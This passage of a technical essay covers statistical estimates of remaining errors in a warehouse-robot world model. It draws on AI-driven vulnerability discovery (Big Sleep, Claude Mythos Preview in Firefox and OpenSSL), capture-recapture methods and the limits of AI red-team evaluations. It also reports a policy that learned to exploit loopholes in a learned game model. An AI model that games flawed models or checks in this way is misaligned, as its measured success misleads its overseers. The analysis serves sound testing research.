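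Evidence from the planner goes out of date faster than the rest of the log. The planner uses the world model to choose its plans, so its distribution changes when the engineers repair the model. Once they correct the prediction for the corner, the planner will choose whichever plan now looks best, and that plan may rely on another error that neither searcher has found. The random sampler does not use the model to choose its plans, so the engineers can reuse its stored rollouts, but they have to generate new plans from the planner after every repair.

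## What stronger searchers found after earlier searches had slowed

So far, only arithmetic has supported the claim that a stronger searcher can find errors that could not be inferred from the log. Software security provides real examples. Since 2023, several organisations have used large language models to look for flaws in programs that fuzzers had already tested for years.

To test an estimator this way, someone would have to search a program for a long time, publish an estimate of what was left to find, and then run a stronger searcher on the same program. None of the developers in the cases below reports such an estimate. Liyanage and colleagues came closest by estimating how much of the video library FFmpeg a fuzzer could reach, but they counted blocks of code rather than flaws. These cases therefore show how much two searchers can differ in reach, but they do not test Good-Turing or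 Chao1.

Running the earlier fuzzer for longer might have found a flaw that it triggers only rarely, but could not have found one that it can never trigger.

### Code the fuzzers could not reach

OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, tests only the code that its fuzz targets reach. A fuzz target is a short program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to one part of a library, and until recently people wrote all of them by hand. In an early trial, a language model wrote a target for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Google (2023) reported that this target rediscovered a known flaw in code that no fuzzer had covered before.

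By November 2024, the generated targets had added over 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 projects, and Google (2024) had reported 26 new vulnerabilities to the maintainers. The projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of the vulnerabilities, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and no existing target could reach it. It therefore belongs to the zero-probability group, like the warehouse errors that need a crate heavier than the sampler ever draws.

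The 26 vulnerabilities are few compared with the more than 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz has found in eight years, an average of about 26 a week. OSS-Fuzz has found most of its vulnerabilities with ordinary targets.

Another of the 26 fits the zero-probability group less clearly. The project cJSON already had a human-written target for one function, and a generated target found a new flaw in it. Google explains that running every line of a function does not exercise every state it can be in, since different flags and settings lead to different behaviour. A tester who counted lines as species would have seen nothing new in cJSON while the flaw remained.

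### A flaw in SQLite and 150 hours of fuzzing

Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google's security researchers built with Google DeepMind. In October 2024 it found a memory error in SQLite, a database engine that fuzzers had tested heavily. The researchers had given the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for any related problems that remained. The error had not yet appeared in an official release, so it had not survived years of testing.

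Google Project Zero (2024) checked why the fuzzers had missed the SQLite flaw. OSS-Fuzz's target did not include the extension that contained it, and another target used an older version of the function that did not have it, so neither could reach the flaw. But AFL also found nothing in 150 CPU-hours when the researchers ran it on a build that contained the flaw, with the necessary keywords among its starting inputs. They suggest that AFL has reached "a natural saturation point" on SQLite after years of use.

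That second result is weaker evidence than it sounds. AFL did not find the flaw in 150 CPU-hours, so the Poisson limit of 3.7/n puts its rate of finding it below about one in 40 CPU-hours. This limit is only rough, because AFL learns as it runs. A fuzzer that needed 500 hours on average would also usually find nothing in 150, and 500 hours is very little for a service like OSS-Fuzz. The researchers call their results highly experimental and think a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

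Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw in 2025, this time in released software. It affected every version before 3.50.2, according to The Hacker News (2025).

### Claude Mythos Preview on heavily tested programs

The largest claims concern Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes giving an agent a copy of a program, its source code, and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, makes a guess, runs the program to check the guess, and repeats.

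Their clearest example of a better search succeeding where others had already looked is a flaw in FFmpeg. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg heavily and written papers on how to do it. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite of the code turned it into a vulnerability. The flaw causes a failure only when a count that stays tiny in ordinary videos becomes enormous. According to Anthropic's announcement, as relayed by MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet*, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

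If those five million visits were independent, the chance of failure per visit would probably be below one in a million, but that figure is little help in predicting whether a searcher that reads the code and deliberately tries extreme values will trigger a failure. Counting code as species would not have helped either, because a line that tests run so often adds nothing to f1. The one-day estimate that Liyanage and colleagues made for FFmpeg would have counted a block containing such a line as covered.

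The oldest flaw in the report had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini and colleagues do not describe how much fuzzing that code had received, so the case is better evidence about human review than about fuzzers. They ran their agent on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

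Several dozen findings in a thousand runs is a high rate, and it suggests the new search was far from exhausted. We can't turn it into a Good-Turing estimate without the number of findings that came up exactly once. The researchers also started each agent from a different file, partly so that the agents would not find the same bug hundreds of times. This saves money, but it makes nearly every finding in the log a singleton, as happens when the warehouse falsifier avoids plans like those that have already failed.

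### A comparison with the same number of runs

Most before-and-after comparisons combine a better searcher with more effort, but Carlini and colleagues also made one with the number of runs held fixed. They ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, and graded the worst crash from each run from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

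| Severity of crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

The stronger model found a little over twice as many mild crashes as the weaker one. It also found ten of the most severe crashes on fully patched software, where the weaker model had found none. A multiplier estimated from mild crashes would therefore have been badly wrong for severe ones. The warehouse engineers run the same risk if they lower their severity threshold to get enough failures to count, and then assume that a planner will run into severe errors at a proportionate rate.

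The severity scale partly measures how far a model can develop a crash after finding it, so the ten need not be rarer flaws than the 595. The figures also count crashes, and Carlini and colleagues do not report how many distinct bugs caused them or how many of those bugs were already known.

Outsiders can check only a small part of the rest. Fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities had been fully patched when Anthropic published, so it withheld details of nearly all of them. But security contractors it hired reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

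### 271 bugs in one release of Firefox

Firefox is a better documented case, because the maintainers counted the bugs and fixed them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Firefox 150 alone included fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, which means that normal use of the browser, such as visiting a page, can trigger them.

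| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other language models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |

The last three rows are each a third of 111, since Mozilla gives only a rough split. Even so, the older techniques alone produced more fixes in April than all sources together did in a typical month of 2025. We can't call the earlier search of Firefox finished, because its low, steady rate of discovery is also what we would see if the testers were mostly keeping up with bugs in newly written code.

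Many of the new finds were old, however. The dozen reports that Mozilla chose to publish include a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one. They also include both kinds of miss:

- Some were in places fuzzers handle badly. Several involve the boundary between the process that displays web pages and the more privileged one that controls the browser, and Mozilla says such bugs are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing. Another appears only after a person picks a colour from a menu, a step that the agent simulated by changing the test version of the browser.
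- Others were in well-tested code. Internal and external researchers had extensively fuzzed the part of the JavaScript engine where one bug was found. Another, in the handling of tables, needs only a very small test page, but fuzzers had missed it for years.

Mozilla describes its selection as somewhat arbitrary, so the dozen can't tell us how the 271 divide.

An earlier search with a weaker model, Opus 4.6, led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, according to the Mozilla announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). The later count of 271 is about twelve times as high, but Mozilla had meanwhile built its own system for running many agents in parallel, each assigned to one file, and for removing duplicates. It credits the improvement to both the models and this system, and doesn't publish the number of runs. Where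 Carlini and colleagues held the number of runs fixed, the ratio for mild crashes was only a little over two.

Mozilla said it had seen no bug from the stronger searcher that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The article also quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". A program of fixed size has a finite number of defects, but that doesn't tell us whether 50 or 5,000 are left. A few weeks later, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all the latent bugs in Firefox.

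Outside researchers had previously escaped Firefox's protections several times by tampering with shared objects in the privileged process. Mozilla then changed the design so that these objects can't be modified by default, rather than fixing each case. When it went through the agents' logs, it found many attempts to use this route, all of which the new design had stopped. These attempts show that a strong searcher had looked for such bugs and failed to find any, whereas the absence of bugs alone could have meant that nobody had looked.

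### The same searcher with more machines

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined what to expect from adding computers without changing the searcher. They used two guided fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, in campaigns that added up to more than four years of processor time. They calculated the effect of extra machines by treating a campaign on twice as many machines as the recorded campaign run at double speed. This favours the fuzzer, because real machines would lose some time to coordination.

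Each doubling of the number of machines led to roughly the same number of additional discoveries. In one set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, a straight line explained at least 97% of the variation in the number found when the number of machines was plotted on a logarithmic scale. Adding machines was much more effective at finding the same flaws faster. With 512 machines instead of one, the fuzzer needed under a minute to match what had taken nearly six hours.

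The reason is that each doubling lets the search find errors about half as common as those before. If there are similar numbers of errors at each level of rarity, each doubling finds a similar number. In the warehouse log, f1 would then stay constant as the search continues. With f1 fixed at 12, the chance of a new class after n rollouts is 12/n, so the sampler should find 12 × ln 2, or about eight, new classes when the engineers double the 10,000 rollouts. The Good-Toulmin formula gave nine. With a hundred times as many rollouts, the sampler should find 12 × ln 100, or about 55, new classes, but the rollouts would take nearly two years at a minute each.

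Böhme and Falk give an example in which Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then runs 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical ones. After Google fixes them, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines finds one at about 15% or less. This looks too low for their own rule, since five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines averages about 0.75 per doubling.

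The rule also had exceptions. For wireshark, a network analysis program, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In three months of fuzzing libxml2, discoveries followed one straight line for a while, then sped up and followed another. A prediction from the first line would have been too low, and the tester could not have known this from how well the line fit.

Böhme and Falk limit the rule to attackers who run the same fuzzer in the same way, an assumption that did not hold for the language models. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* conjectures from its model of fuzzing that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. The logic is sound, because the year-long campaign gets between three and four doublings beyond its first month, whereas each new fuzzer starts with errors that are easy for it to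 find and may be hard for the others.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

If searchers differ, they should often find different flaws in the same program. Security researchers have measured how often searchers find the same flaws, because a government that keeps a vulnerability secret for its own use needs to know how likely someone else is to find it.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from bug trackers and counted how many had been reported by at least two parties. In the same year, the research organisation RAND counted how many vulnerabilities in a private collection, gathered between 2002 and 2016, had become public. CyberScoop gives RAND's rates for several time spans.

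| Vulnerabilities | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|
| Android | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Chrome | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 3.4% |
| All four projects | 12.7% |
| RAND's collection, after 90 days | 0.87% |
| RAND's collection, after a year | 5.7% |
| RAND's collection, after 14 years | 40% |

In a public bug tracker, reports of a flaw stop once the developers publish a fix, so Herr and colleagues could observe only a short window. For Chrome and Android, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The rates would probably have been higher if every flaw had gone unfixed for a year. RAND's vulnerabilities stayed secret, which gave others much more time to find them, yet the rate after a year was lower. Selection is one likely cause, since the owners of such a collection have good reason to prefer flaws that others will not find. Lawfare's *Adding Data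 to the VEP Debate* notes that the data set is small and may be unusual.

The first version of the study by Herr and colleagues counted as rediscoveries some duplicates that Google's own fuzzing system had created automatically, and others that came from one person reporting the same bug more than once. Removing these, along with other corrections, lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. The OpenSSL rate is based on only two duplicates.

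Applying Chao1 to these duplicates gives a meaningless estimate, because fixing a bug prevents further sightings and so produces singletons. The same happens when the warehouse engineers repair each error on discovery. Of Chrome's 1,798 vulnerabilities, 195 had at least two reporters and 1,603 had one, so the formula would give 1,603² / (2 × 195), or about 6,600 still hidden.

Low overlap is also ambiguous. Two searchers will rarely find the same flaw if a program has a great many equally rare ones, or if they search in different ways, even when there are few flaws. The rates in the table don't show which explanation is right. They do show that a search by one party, however capable, leaves much for others to find. After 14 years, the rest of the world had found fewer than half of the flaws in RAND's collection.

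### Policies that learned to exploit a world model

For world models, the equivalent of a new searcher is a planner or a trained policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well in the model and badly in reality. An early example is David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which used 10,000 games played at random to train a model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player, then trained a policy entirely inside that model. In early attempts, the policy learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

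The score in this game is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber varied how random the model's predictions were. At the normal setting, the policy averaged 1,145 in the model and 868 in the real game. With slightly more randomness, which made loopholes harder to rely on, it averaged 918 in the model and 1,092 in the real game. With almost no randomness, it averaged 2,086 in the model and 193 in the real game, where a player moving at random averaged 210.

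The last result has a different cause from the loopholes. With so little randomness, the model's monsters hardly ever fired whatever the policy did, so a few random test games would have revealed the error. The vanishing fireballs depended on particular movements that the policy learned because the model rewarded them, and a random player would seldom make those movements. Only errors of this second kind are easier to find with a planner than by random sampling. Ha and Schmidhuber did not estimate beforehand how many errors their model had, so this case, too, shows which errors a search can reach but does not test an estimate.

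A planner may also do badly without any severe error to exploit. In the PushT comparison by Shi and colleagues, choosing plans with the world model worked less well than choosing them with the simulator, even on the few randomly chosen inputs. A model that ranked plans poorly for any reason would give the same result, so this does not show that the planner favored plans whose outcomes the model overestimated. To test for that, the engineers could compare the predicted and actual outcomes of the plans the planner chose with those of the plans it rejected. If the predictions are too optimistic mainly for the chosen plans, the planner is choosing plans because of the model's errors.

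## Checking an estimate and stating what it supports

The warehouse engineers can test their estimator before anyone relies on it, although the security cases do not test one. The easiest check needs only the rollouts they already have.

### Predicting the second half of the log from the first

The engineers split the log after rollout 5,000 and count the singletons in the first half. Dividing that count by 5,000 gives the Good-Turing estimate of how often a later rollout will show a class that the first half lacks. The second half also has 5,000 rollouts, so the number of them that show such a class should roughly equal the number of singletons. For a log like the warehouse's, both numbers should be about 12, and the 12 later rollouts should belong to about eight new classes.

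Lee and Böhme judged their estimator by the same comparison. In their run on Freetype2, they compared the two counts at five points between one minute and 24 hours, and the counts never differed by more than four.

The check works only if the engineers keep the log in its original order. If they shuffle it first, the two counts agree on average for any log, including one from a falsifier that learns. A class seen k times in total has a k/2^k chance of appearing exactly once in the first half, which adds one to the first count. It has a 1/2^k chance of falling entirely into the second half, which adds k rollouts to the second count. Both averages are k/2^k, so a shuffled log can fail the check only by chance.

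When the log is kept in its original order, the check detects a search that adapts. Suppose each of the three falsifiers with different logs found 32 classes in the first half of its search and eight more in the second.

| After the first sighting of a class, the falsifier | Singletons in the first half | Later rollouts showing a class the first half lacks |
|---|---|---|
| continues to sample at random | about 12 | about 12 |
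| runs five small variations of the failing plan | 0 | at least 48 |
| avoids that kind of plan from then on | 32 | 8 |

If the second count is much higher, the falsifier was probably repeating its failures, although switching to a new version of the world model halfway through could have the same effect. If it is much lower, the falsifier was avoiding repeats, or whoever sorted the failures started using broader classes.

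Shuffling can still show how large a difference chance can produce. Across many shuffles of the warehouse log, the two counts would typically differ by about six, so 12 against 20 is no cause for concern, while 12 against 40 would be. With so few singletons, the check could miss a fairly serious fault.

A log that passes can still lack any number of very rare errors, since these would almost certainly be missing from both halves.

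### Planting known errors

The engineers can also make a copy of the world model, put 20 errors into it on purpose and run the falsifier on the copy. Suppose it finds 15 of them, or 75%. If it finds real errors equally well, the 40 real errors it found are 75% of the total, so the total is 40/0.75, or about 53. That is close to the 52 from Chao1. But with only 20 planted errors, finding 15 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 51% to 91%, so the total could be anywhere from 44 to 79.

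Harlan Mills, then at IBM, proposed this for software in 1972. It uses the same arithmetic as the ecologists' calculation for marked animals, and it works only if planted and real errors are equally hard to find. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, report that John Musa and others objected that planted defects are much easier to find. If the falsifier finds 75% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the true total is 100.

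When engineers plant errors to test a random sampler, the size they choose for each error largely determines whether the sampler finds it. In 10,000 rollouts, the sampler will almost certainly find an error that affects one rollout in 1,000 and almost certainly miss one that affects one in a million. The share of planted errors it finds therefore can't be used to estimate how many real errors there are, but planting errors is still a good way to test the equipment. An error that affects one rollout in 1,000 should appear about ten times in 10,000 rollouts, so if it is missing from the log, some step between the rollout and the log has almost certainly lost it. This test takes little compute, because the engineers can reuse the stored reference results and run only the altered world model.

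Nobody can calculate in advance which planted errors a guided falsifier will find, so the share it finds measures its ability to find errors, at least those like the planted ones.

In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven automated systems searched real open-source programs for 63 planted vulnerabilities. The organizers made most of these by hand, modelled on past bugs, so that language models could not have seen them in training. The systems found 54, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had first announced 70 planted vulnerabilities, which would have made the rate 77%, so the organizers of such a test need to keep a careful list of the errors they plant.

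The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the competition, counted 25. Mills's calculation would give a total of 25/0.86, or about 29, but it is very hard to believe that only four remained undiscovered in 54 million lines of code.

The planted vulnerabilities were probably much easier to find than the remaining real ones. Many of the programs had been through years of fuzzing, which would already have removed most of the easy real bugs, but the planted ones were new. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer for up to six hours, it found 34 of the 63. The organizers had made the planted ones in some programs easy on purpose, to test how well the systems repaired them. Errors planted in a world model after months of falsification and repair would also be easier to find than the real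 ones that are left.

The planted vulnerabilities were more useful for learning why systems missed things they should have found. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these misses to practical faults rather than a lack of skill, and most of these faults have a counterpart in the warehouse.

| What went wrong in the competition | What could go wrong in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| One flaw was visible only to a particular checking tool, and only one system handled it | The error measure ignores something, such as a crate that tips over without moving |
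| One flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once threw it away | The rule for retesting failures discards errors that occur only some of the time |
| Five flaws in one function differed only in their line numbers, and some systems merged them | The grouping rule puts distinct errors into one class |
| Repeated timeouts from one flaw kept the search from reaching others | An early error in a rollout hides a later one |

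The engineers should remove planted errors from the counts before they compute f1 and f2, since they know how those errors got there.

### Comparing the log with a second searcher

Suppose another team tests the same world model with a different falsifier and finds 25 error classes, 10 of which the random sampler had also found. The second falsifier has therefore found 10 of the first one's 40 classes, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all classes, its 25 are a quarter of the total, which is

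40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it with animals that they mark, release and try to catch again. Briand and colleagues mention a version by Basin that treats the errors found by one software tester as the marked animals for a second tester, so nobody has to plant errors.

The two teams have now found 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 classes between them. Chao1's estimate of 52 was therefore too low, which is possible because Chao1 estimates a lower bound. The estimate of 100 is much less certain than the count of 55. Its standard deviation from chance alone is about 18, and it also depends on assumptions that may be false.

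Estimating the total number of errors from the overlap between two falsifiers' findings assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose a world model has 30 easy errors, each of which a falsifier finds 90% of the time, and 200 hard ones, each of which it finds 5% of the time. Two falsifiers would each find about 37 errors, and about 25 of these would be the same. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 55 errors, when there are actually 230. The easy errors produce most of the overlap, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

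The AI Cyber Challenge can be used to check an estimate because the number of planted vulnerabilities, 63, is known. Zhang and colleagues report that the competing systems found 22 that the ordinary fuzzer missed. If these are among the 54 that DARPA credits to the competing systems, the fuzzer also found the other 32. The fuzzer found 34 in total, so capture-recapture gives an estimate of 34 × 54 / 32, or about 57 vulnerabilities. That implies that the fuzzer and the competing systems both missed about one, but they both missed seven. The overlap was probably higher than it would be for unrelated searchers because nearly all the competing systems also ran ordinary fuzzers.

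Two teams of falsifiers can also find too few errors in common, which makes the estimate too high. This happens if the second team has seen the first team's log and avoids those errors, or if it tests only narrow aisles while the first tested mostly open floor. The second team should therefore cover the same situations without seeing the first team's results. Both teams' failures should also go through the same grouping rule, because otherwise the teams may describe one error in two ways and it won't be counted as shared.

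A second run of the same sampler would add little. If the engineers treated the two halves of their log as two searchers, each half would have about 32 classes, and the two would have about 23 or 24 in common. That gives an estimated total of about 43 classes, lower than Chao1's 52.

If the two falsifiers have no errors in common, the formula divides by zero. If both drew at random from the same errors, the lack of overlap suggests a very large total, because with fewer than about 360 classes, samples of 40 and 25 would nearly always share at least one. But there would also be no overlap if each falsifier can reach only errors that the other can't, and then there might be no more than the 65 already found. The engineers can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. In either case, one falsifier's log is a poor guide to what the other will find, and the engineers should not expect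 it to predict the planner's errors.

The engineers can check whether the random sampler could have found the 15 classes that only the second falsifier found. Generating situations and plans from the sampler without simulating them takes almost no compute, so the engineers could generate ten million and count how many meet the conditions of each new class, for example a sharp turn at full speed in a narrow aisle. If a class comes up once in 20,000, it is the kind of error that Chao1 was estimating, and the sampler missed it by chance. If it never comes up in ten million, the sampler would practically never have found it.

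### How capture-recapture performed in software inspections

The best evidence on capture-recapture in software comes from inspections, in which several people read a document separately and list its defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* traces the method's use in inspections to 1992. In one of the earliest applications, nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so the researchers could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

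Briand and colleagues compared estimates of the number of defects with known totals, using experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in which software professionals had inspected requirements documents. One document described a cash machine in 17 pages and had 29 defects, and another described a parking garage in 16 pages and had 27. The writers of these two documents had introduced the defects by accident. The other two documents came from real satellite projects, and their defects were found later in development.

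The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the estimators was accurate enough, and some estimates were substantially too low. With four or more, Briand and colleagues recommend a jackknife estimator that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Ecologists' rule of thumb is to run at least five rounds of trapping, and preferably seven or ten.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of defects, because software does not fully meet the method's assumptions. They improved the estimates by grouping defects and applying a correction based on experience. A simpler correction is to measure how far off earlier estimates were and adjust new ones by the same proportion. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for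 estimating software defect content* (2000) tested this correction, identified theoretical limits to it, and confirmed them in the data.

Two falsifiers correspond to two inspectors, and inspection estimates were least reliable with so few inspectors. The engineers should therefore treat 100 as a rough estimate, more likely too low than too high unless the falsifiers searched in different places. They would do better with four or five different falsifiers and a jackknife estimate based on the number of classes that only one of them found.

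### How small a risk testing can establish

Suppose the engineers repair every known error and then run n fresh random rollouts without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is about e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so they can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The earlier limit of 3.7/n is higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.) The engineers therefore need about 3,000 rollouts without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million.

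Some industries require rates far below that. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives two examples. The software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, which testers can check. Aircraft flight control software may have to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

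Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that no statistical method can establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software in practice. They found that reliability growth models, which fit a curve to past failures as the Goel-Okumoto model does, still require too much testing. Even if n tests pass without a failure, someone who started with no idea of the failure rate should put the chance that the next n will all pass at only about one half.

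Redundancy does not get around the limit either. Suppose the engineers build a second world model separately and let the robot act only when the two agree. If each has a 0.12% chance of an undiscovered error and the errors are independent, both models will be wrong about 1.4 times in a million. Butler and Finelli call the independence assumption problematic for separately written programs, because experiments can't confirm it at such low rates. Two world models trained on the same data could well be wrong in the same place.

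Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out when a clean test is evidence of safety at all. Suppose the failure rate is either p or half of p. A run of n independent tests with no failures multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

A run of tests that finds no errors lowers the odds that the error rate is p rather than p/2. If p is 1%, a clean run of 520 tests, the size of a widely used set of harmful prompts, lowers the odds by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If p is 0.1%, the same run lowers the odds only to 0.77 of what they were, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 44% chance. Reducing the odds tenfold takes about 460 clean tests if p is 1%, 4,600 if it is 0.1% and 46,000 if it is 0.01%. With a limit of 100,000 tests, a clean run cannot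 halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Kaur calls the mathematics elementary, but two of its consequences are easy to miss. First, similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide only about as much evidence as 270 independent ones. Second, a search that chooses each test based on earlier results counts as one trial, however many tests it runs.

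To interpret a clean result from such a search, the engineers need to know how often the search succeeds on a model known to have the problem. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report that rate. Shi and colleagues' PushT experiments provide it for one world model. Even their best searcher, BasinLens, found no severe error in 45% of runs, so a single clean run would be weak evidence that a new model was better than the one they tested. Four clean BasinLens runs in a row would be reasonable evidence, because a model as bad as that one would produce them only about 4% of the time. Meeting the same standard would take six clean runs of GP-UCB or 26 of random search. Even then, the new model could have a few severe errors that are harder to find.

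### Two claims about the warehouse robot

A written claim should let a reader reconstruct what the engineers counted. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, whose model card reported a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, but readers can't work out what share of responses were harmful, because the testers sampled five responses to each prompt. The warehouse claim needs to define the unit it counts, the searcher, and the limit it assumes for the planner.

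The evidence supports this claim:

A random sampler drew 10,000 independent rollouts from one fixed distribution and ran them on version 1 of the world model. A rollout failed if the robot or the crate ended more than 15 centimetres from its position in the reference simulator. The engineers sorted failures into classes by kind of error and load, under a rule they wrote before the search. They found 40 classes, 12 of them only once, so the estimated chance that the next rollout from this sampler shows a new class is 0.12%, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.22%. The planner meets the same mix of situations, draws 1,000 proposals from the same sampler and picks at random among the best 100. It is therefore at most ten times as likely as the sampler to choose any given plan, and its risk of meeting a new class of error is at most about 1.2% per choice, or 2.2% at the upper end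 of the interval.

The claim includes the interval because the estimate alone is often below the true value, as in the simulations by Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas. The limit on the planner is credible because the engineers built the planner to obey it and can check its code.

The evidence does not support this claim, although it uses the same log:

A random sampler drew 10,000 independent rollouts and ran them on version 1 of the world model. A rollout failed if the robot or the crate ended more than 15 centimetres from its position in the reference simulator, and failures were sorted into classes by kind of error and load. The sampler found 40 of an estimated 52 error classes, which leaves 12 undiscovered, with a 95% interval from 3 to 45. The planner takes the best of 1,000 proposals and is no more likely than the sampler to choose a plan with an undiscovered error, so its risk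 of meeting one is at most 0.22% per choice.

The claim presents Chao1's lower bound as the total, and its interval covers only chance variation in the counts. The second falsifier has already found 15 classes that the sampler missed, more than the 12 that supposedly remained.

The limit on the planner is a worse mistake because nothing in the log supports it. At the upper end of the interval, the risk for the best of 1,000 proposals could reach 89%. To claim a limit of 0.22% for this planner, the engineers would have to test about 1,700 of its own plans and find no error class among them that appears only once in the whole log.
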